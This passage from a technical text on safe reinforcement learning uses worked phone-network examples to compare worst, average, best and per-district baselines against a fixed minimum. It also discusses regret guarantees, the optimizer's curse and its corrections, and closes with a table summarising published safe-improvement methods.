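The remedy is to keep measuring the baseline and to check both it and the learner against the fixed minimum. This requires regularly setting aside some runs for the old controller. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20, then 64 runs give a standard error of 2.5, enough to distinguish a true score of 50 from the minimum of 55 with reasonable confidence. For a controller that acts every minute, these runs may take a few days. If conditions change faster than that, the measurement will be out of date before the runs finish.

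Formal shields have the same problem. If the water company replaces the tank's valve with one that lets in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres can raise the level to 102 before the valve may close again, and the shield would still allow it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists maintaining guarantees in a changing world as an open challenge. Changing conditions also affect bounds based on a proxy, because the correlation they rely on comes from how the baseline behaved under the old conditions.

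An operator who detects the change still needs something to replace the baseline. For a shielded system that enters a state with no safe action, the designer must have defined a response in advance, such as braking or landing. A drone can land, but switching off a phone network would leave its users without service. The network's operator needs another controller that still meets the minimum, or engineers who can set the parameters by hand.

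## Average, best and worst baseline compared

An operator who keeps several acceptable controllers in reserve also has to decide which of them a learner must match. Take an invented example. A phone network covers a north and a south district with equal traffic, and a policy's overall score is the mean of its two district scores. The operator admits any controller that scores at least 60 overall, and three qualify:

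| Controller | North | South | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| C | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The worst overall score is 64, the average 68 and the best 70. The operator could also run A in the north and B in the south, which would score 90 in both. If the district is the state, 90 is therefore the state-wise best baseline. Three learners face the four tests, with no slack:

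| Learner (north/south) | Overall | Worst: 64 | Average: 68 | Best: 70 | Best in each district: 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/45 | 70 | passes | passes | passes | fails in the south |
| 66/66 | 66 | passes | fails | fails | fails in both |
| 80/80 | 80 | passes | passes | passes | fails in both |

The 95/45 learner passes every overall test, but users in the south get worse service from it than from any of the controllers. Its 5-point lead over A in the north offsets the 5 points it loses to A in the south. The 80/80 learner beats every controller overall by at least 10 points, but is still 10 points below what the operator could get by switching between A and B. That standard is realistic here because anyone can see which district a cell is in. In tasks where actions change the state, following the best baseline in each state still does at least as well as any single baseline, but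 the learner has to estimate the baselines' values.

### Testing each district separately

An operator who cares about the south can apply the tests there as well:

| Comparison point in each district | Required score in both | Learners that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 50 | 66/66 and 80/80 |
| Average | 68 | 80/80 |
| Best | 90 | none |

The 95/45 learner now fails all of them. But the worst score in each district is 50, below the operator's minimum of 60, because the admission criterion applied only to the overall score. If the operator required 60 in each district, A and B would be excluded, leaving only C as a baseline.

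The operator can avoid this by using a controller as a baseline only in districts where it works. This is consistent with Aumayr and colleagues' assumption that a baseline may be safe for just one area of a network. The baselines are then A and C in the north, and B and C in the south. In both districts the worst score is 64, the average is 77 and the best is 90, so every comparison point is above 60. The 66/66 and 80/80 learners both pass the worst-baseline test.

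### Adding a controller to the set

Suppose the operator adds a controller D that scores 60 in both districts, just enough for admission. The average falls from 68 to 66, so the 66/66 learner now passes the average test, although neither the learner nor the network has changed. The worst score drops to 60, while the best stays at 70 and the best in each district stays at 90.

Adding a controller cannot raise the worst score or lower the best, but it can move the average either way. Adding a near copy of A would raise the average to 68.5 without giving the operator a new option. Adding ten controllers like D would lower it to about 62, so a team whose learner has to beat the average has a reason to nominate weak controllers. The operator can prevent this by fixing the list of controllers, or the weight of each, before anyone trains the learner.

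A specialist lowers some comparison points and raises others. Suppose the new controller is a specialist instead of D, scoring 96 in the north and 30 in the south, or 63 overall. The worst score falls to 63 and the average to just under 67, while the best score in the north rises from 90 to 96.

### The guaranteed minimum when conditions change

Every admitted controller scores at least 60, so a learner that passes any of the overall tests without slack does too. The choice of comparison point only affects how far above 60 the learner has to score. This holds for the score the operator measured, under the conditions at the time, and does not cover harms that the score leaves out.

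Now let the south grow until it has 80% of the traffic. No policy gets better or worse in either district, but the overall scores change:

| Policy | Equal traffic | 80% in the south |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 58 |
| B | 70 | 82 |
| C | 64 | 64 |
| Learner 95/45 | 70 | 55 |
| Learner 66/66 | 66 | 66 |
| Learner 80/80 | 80 | 80 |

The 95/45 learner passed every overall test but is now below the minimum. If the operator remeasures only the learners and compares them with the controllers' old figures, the 80/80 learner still looks 10 points better than the best controller. Remeasuring the controllers too shows that B now outperforms that learner. Live baselines, unlike a fixed number, therefore show what is achievable under current conditions.

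The fixed minimum must still apply as well, because the live worst score is now A's 58. Once the operator removes A, the worst score is 64, the average 73 and the best 82. This step matters most for the worst-baseline test, because one failing controller is enough to lower the worst score. If C broke down and scored 20 under equal traffic, the worst score would be 20 and the average 53, but the best would still be 70.

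Some methods account for changing conditions when comparing the learner with the baseline. Kazerouni and colleagues recalculate the baseline's expected reward each round from the features of the option it chooses, so the learner needs less reward from a visitor the baseline would also serve badly. Yang and colleagues evaluate the learner and the baseline on the same random events.

### How chasing the best can mean losing to the worst

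Sometimes the learner does see what every baseline would have earned, as an investor can with several trading rules. *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) studies this case. In each round the learner divides its weight among the baselines, earns the weighted average of their rewards, and then sees all the rewards. Standard algorithms guarantee that after $T$ rounds the learner trails the best single baseline by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$. Even with this guarantee, the learner can earn less than the average of the baselines, and even less than the worst one.

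In one example from Even-Dar and colleagues, one baseline earns 1 in every odd round and the other earns 1 in every even round. Over 10,000 rounds each earns 5,000, so the worst, average and best totals are all 5,000. Suppose the learner starts with equal weights and earns 0.5 in the first round. It then moves 1% of its weight to the baseline that just earned 1. That baseline earns nothing in the second round, so the learner earns 0.49, and its weights then return to equal. The learner loses 0.01 in each pair of rounds and finishes with 4,950. It would have earned 5,000 if it had kept its weights equal throughout. Even-Dar and colleagues note that adding the average of the two baselines as a third does not prevent this loss.

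They prove that the problem affects a wide class of algorithms, including most standard ones. For these algorithms, the shortfall against the best baseline multiplied by the shortfall against the average baseline is at least of order $T$ in the worst case, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, a learner could have a shortfall of 100 against each, or react more slowly and have a shortfall of 1,000 against the best and 10 against the average.

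An algorithm can avoid this trade-off by starting cautiously and reacting more strongly once the baselines' totals have diverged. One such algorithm, Phased Aggression, never trails the baselines' average by more than a constant, however long it runs, but its shortfall against the best baseline can be larger by a roughly logarithmic factor.

A simpler algorithm, BestWorst, never finishes below the worst baseline. It gives all $N$ baselines equal weight until the best leads the worst by $NR$, then starts a standard algorithm that can trail the best by at most $R$. At the switch, the learner's total reward equals the average of the baselines' totals, which is at least $NR/N = R$ above the worst. The standard algorithm can lose at most $R$ of that lead afterwards. With three baselines and $R = 100$, BestWorst switches when the best baseline is 300 ahead of the worst.

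These guarantees concern expected gains and hold for any sequence of rewards, so they still apply when conditions change. But they require knowing the rewards of all the baselines, and only one controller can tilt an antenna at a time. According to earlier work summarised by Wu and colleagues, a learner that sees every result can stay within a constant of a fixed default with almost no increase in its regret against the best option. The increase is much larger when the learner sees only the result of its own choice.

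### Why the best estimate is too high and the worst too low

The example has used exact scores so far, but an operator has only estimates. Suppose three controllers all have a true score of 70 and each estimate has a standard error of 5. The average of the three estimates is unbiased, but the highest tends to be above 70 because it usually comes from a controller that was lucky in its evaluation.

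Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this bias. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces their calculation for three equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors: the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. Here that gives

$$70 + 0.85 \times 5 \approx 74,$$

and by symmetry the lowest estimate averages about 66. With ten such controllers, the bias is 1.54 standard errors, and the figures are about 78 and 62. It shrinks when the true scores are further apart. For A, B and C, with the same standard error, the highest estimate averages about 73 and the lowest about 63.

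Noise therefore makes the best-baseline test too strict and the worst-baseline test too lenient. If all three controllers have a true score of 70, a learner with a true score of 72 is better than all of them but is compared with an estimate that averages 74. A learner with a true score of 67 is worse than all of them but still tends to pass when compared with the lowest estimate.

The same bias affects admission. A controller with a true score of 58 has a 34% chance of an estimate of 60 or more, and when it is admitted, its estimate averages about 63. The set can then contain a controller that is below the minimum but appears to be above it. Requiring an estimate of at least 68 would cut its chance of admission to about 2%, but would also reject C about four times out of five. Reliably keeping C and excluding the weaker controller requires measuring both for longer.

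Designers also select among learners. If they train four and each has a true score of 66, the highest estimate averages about 71, enough to pass the best-baseline test at 70. A single training run also produces many candidates, because the policy changes with every update. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the last policy or the best of those evaluated periodically, which are the usual choices, can be considerably worse than the best policy in the run. They recommend using separate validation runs to choose the policy, within a limit on computation.

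The state-wise best baseline is the hardest to estimate because the operator picks the best-looking controller in each state from only part of the data. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, describes the same problem in a decision tree, where choosing the better-looking option in each branch is sensible but averaging the chosen options' estimates overstates the value of the whole tree. With two districts and the same total number of runs, each controller's estimate in a district has a standard error of about 7. If all three controllers truly score 70 everywhere, the estimated state-wise best averages 76. With ten districts it averages about 83, although switching among these controllers could never truly score more than 70.

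### Correcting the bias

The simplest correction is to choose the best controller with half of the runs and measure it with the other half. Chance results in the first half don't affect the second, so the new estimate is unbiased for that controller. But using only half the runs for each step raises the standard error from 5 to about 7 and makes the operator more likely to choose the wrong controller. Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two results.

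Another correction pulls every estimate towards the average of them all:

$$\hat v_k = w\,\bar y_k + (1-w)\,\bar y, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + e^2}.$$

Here $\bar y_k$ is the controller's own estimate, $\bar y$ the average of all the estimates, $e$ the standard error and $\sigma^2$ the estimated variance of the true scores. If the estimates are 66, 70 and 74 with a standard error of 5, they differ no more than expected by chance, so $\sigma^2$ is zero and all three become 70. With few controllers, $\sigma^2$ is uncertain, and the method can pull the estimate for a much better controller too far toward the average.

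Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared such corrections in simulated experiments and found that none was best in every case. Cross-fitting did best when the options were similar, and the uncorrected estimate did best when they were very different. They also distinguish two errors that a single correction may not fix. Suppose C has the highest estimate, 73, but its true score is 64, while A has the best true score, 70. The estimate overstates C's true score by 9 points and the best true score by 3. The operator would lose the other 6 points by running C instead of A. A best-baseline test needs an accurate estimate of the best true score, while an operator about to deploy C needs an accurate estimate of C's true score.

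Measuring all the controllers under the same conditions also helps. A busy week then lowers every estimate together, and Smith and Winkler's analysis shows that positively correlated errors like these reduce the bias. Fresh data doesn't help if the error lies in the model that scores the policies. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) explains that this kind of bias persists after splitting the data. If a simulator overestimates A's performance, it will do so in both halves of the runs.

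The learner's score is uncertain too, so the operator needs a margin for the difference. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) deploys the learner only if a lower confidence bound on its improvement over the baseline, calculated from separate data, is above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, this method adopted a worse policy at most 5% of the time. Detecting small differences takes a lot of data. If the 66/66 learner and C each have a standard error of 5, the difference between them has a standard error of about 7. Reducing that to 1, half of the true gap, would take 50 times as many runs.

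### Choosing a comparison point

The fixed minimum, preferably applied in each district, matters most for protecting a service. The worst live baseline is a useful additional check once the operator has removed any controller below that minimum. If the network already runs A, however, a replacement should be compared with A. The 66/66 learner passes the worst-baseline test, but switching to it would lower the overall score from 70 to 66.

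For exploration, a lower comparison point works like slack. Suppose the learner must keep its cumulative score above the comparison point, has A to fall back on, and wants to try a policy that might score only 40:

| Comparison point | Added by each step on A | Used by one trial | Steps on A before a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst: 64 | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| Average: 68 | 2 | 28 | 14 |
| Best: 70 | 0 | 30 | no number is enough |

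If a learner must match the best baseline with no slack, following that baseline never builds the surplus needed for an uncertain trial. Running A in the north and B in the south would build one, because this combination scores 90 per step, 20 more than even the best baseline.

An operator who wants to require improvement should use the best baseline, or the best in each district if the controllers have different strengths. The average is the expected score of a controller picked at random, so it suits an operator who doesn't know which is best. It can also be estimated more precisely, with a standard error of about 3 in the example, compared with 5 for a single controller. But its value depends heavily on which controllers are in the set.

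Most of the methods described earlier use a single baseline, for which the worst, average and best are the same number. They differ in what they compare, when the comparison applies and how firmly it holds:

| Case | What is compared | Comparison point | Period | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumayr and colleagues, State Predictor | forecast result of one action | best baseline proposal in the current state | every step | no proof; simulations with six random seeds |
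| Aumayr and colleagues, k-Shield | average reward of recent episodes | the system's own earlier reward | during the handover | no proof; simulations with six random seeds |
| Wu and colleagues, Conservative UCB | expected total reward | a share of one default's | every round | high probability |
| Garcelon and colleagues, CUCRL2 | expected total reward of the policies played | a share of one baseline's | every step of learning | high probability |
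| Li and colleagues, StepMix | value of the policy in one episode | one baseline's value minus a margin | every episode | high probability |
| Yang and colleagues, anytime-competitive learning | actual total cost | one baseline's cost under the same events, plus an allowance | every round of every run | certain, if the designer's constants are right |
| PI-SRL | distance from familiar states | none for performance | training | no limit on the loss |
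| JIRL | agreement with the baseline's actions | none for performance | training | no limit on the loss |
| REGUARD | performance of a finished controller | best of several heuristics under the same conditions | after training | finds failures but does not limit the loss |
| *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* | worst-case gain over the plausible models | one baseline in the same model | after deployment | high probability, but NP-hard to compute exactly |
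| Laroche and colleagues, SPIBB | expected return of the new policy | return of the baseline behind the log, minus $\zeta$ | after deployment | high probability in theory; experiments at practical thresholds |
| DeepSPI | expected return after an update | the learner's own current policy | every update | proved if the learner knows each action's exact advantage |
| Cheng and colleagues, MAMBA | expected return of the best policy found | best baseline in each state | finished policy only | in expectation, up to learning errors |
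| SPACE | expected total cost | a fixed limit, whatever the baseline's cost | finished policy | met the limit in simulations, after some violations in training |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, $\chi^2$ penalty | true reward, inferred from a proxy | one baseline's true reward | finished policy | proved for a known correlation |
| Even-Dar and colleagues, Phased Aggression | expected total reward | average baseline, minus a constant | whole run | holds for any sequence of rewards |
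| Even-Dar and colleagues, BestWorst | expected total reward | worst baseline | whole run | holds for any sequence of rewards |
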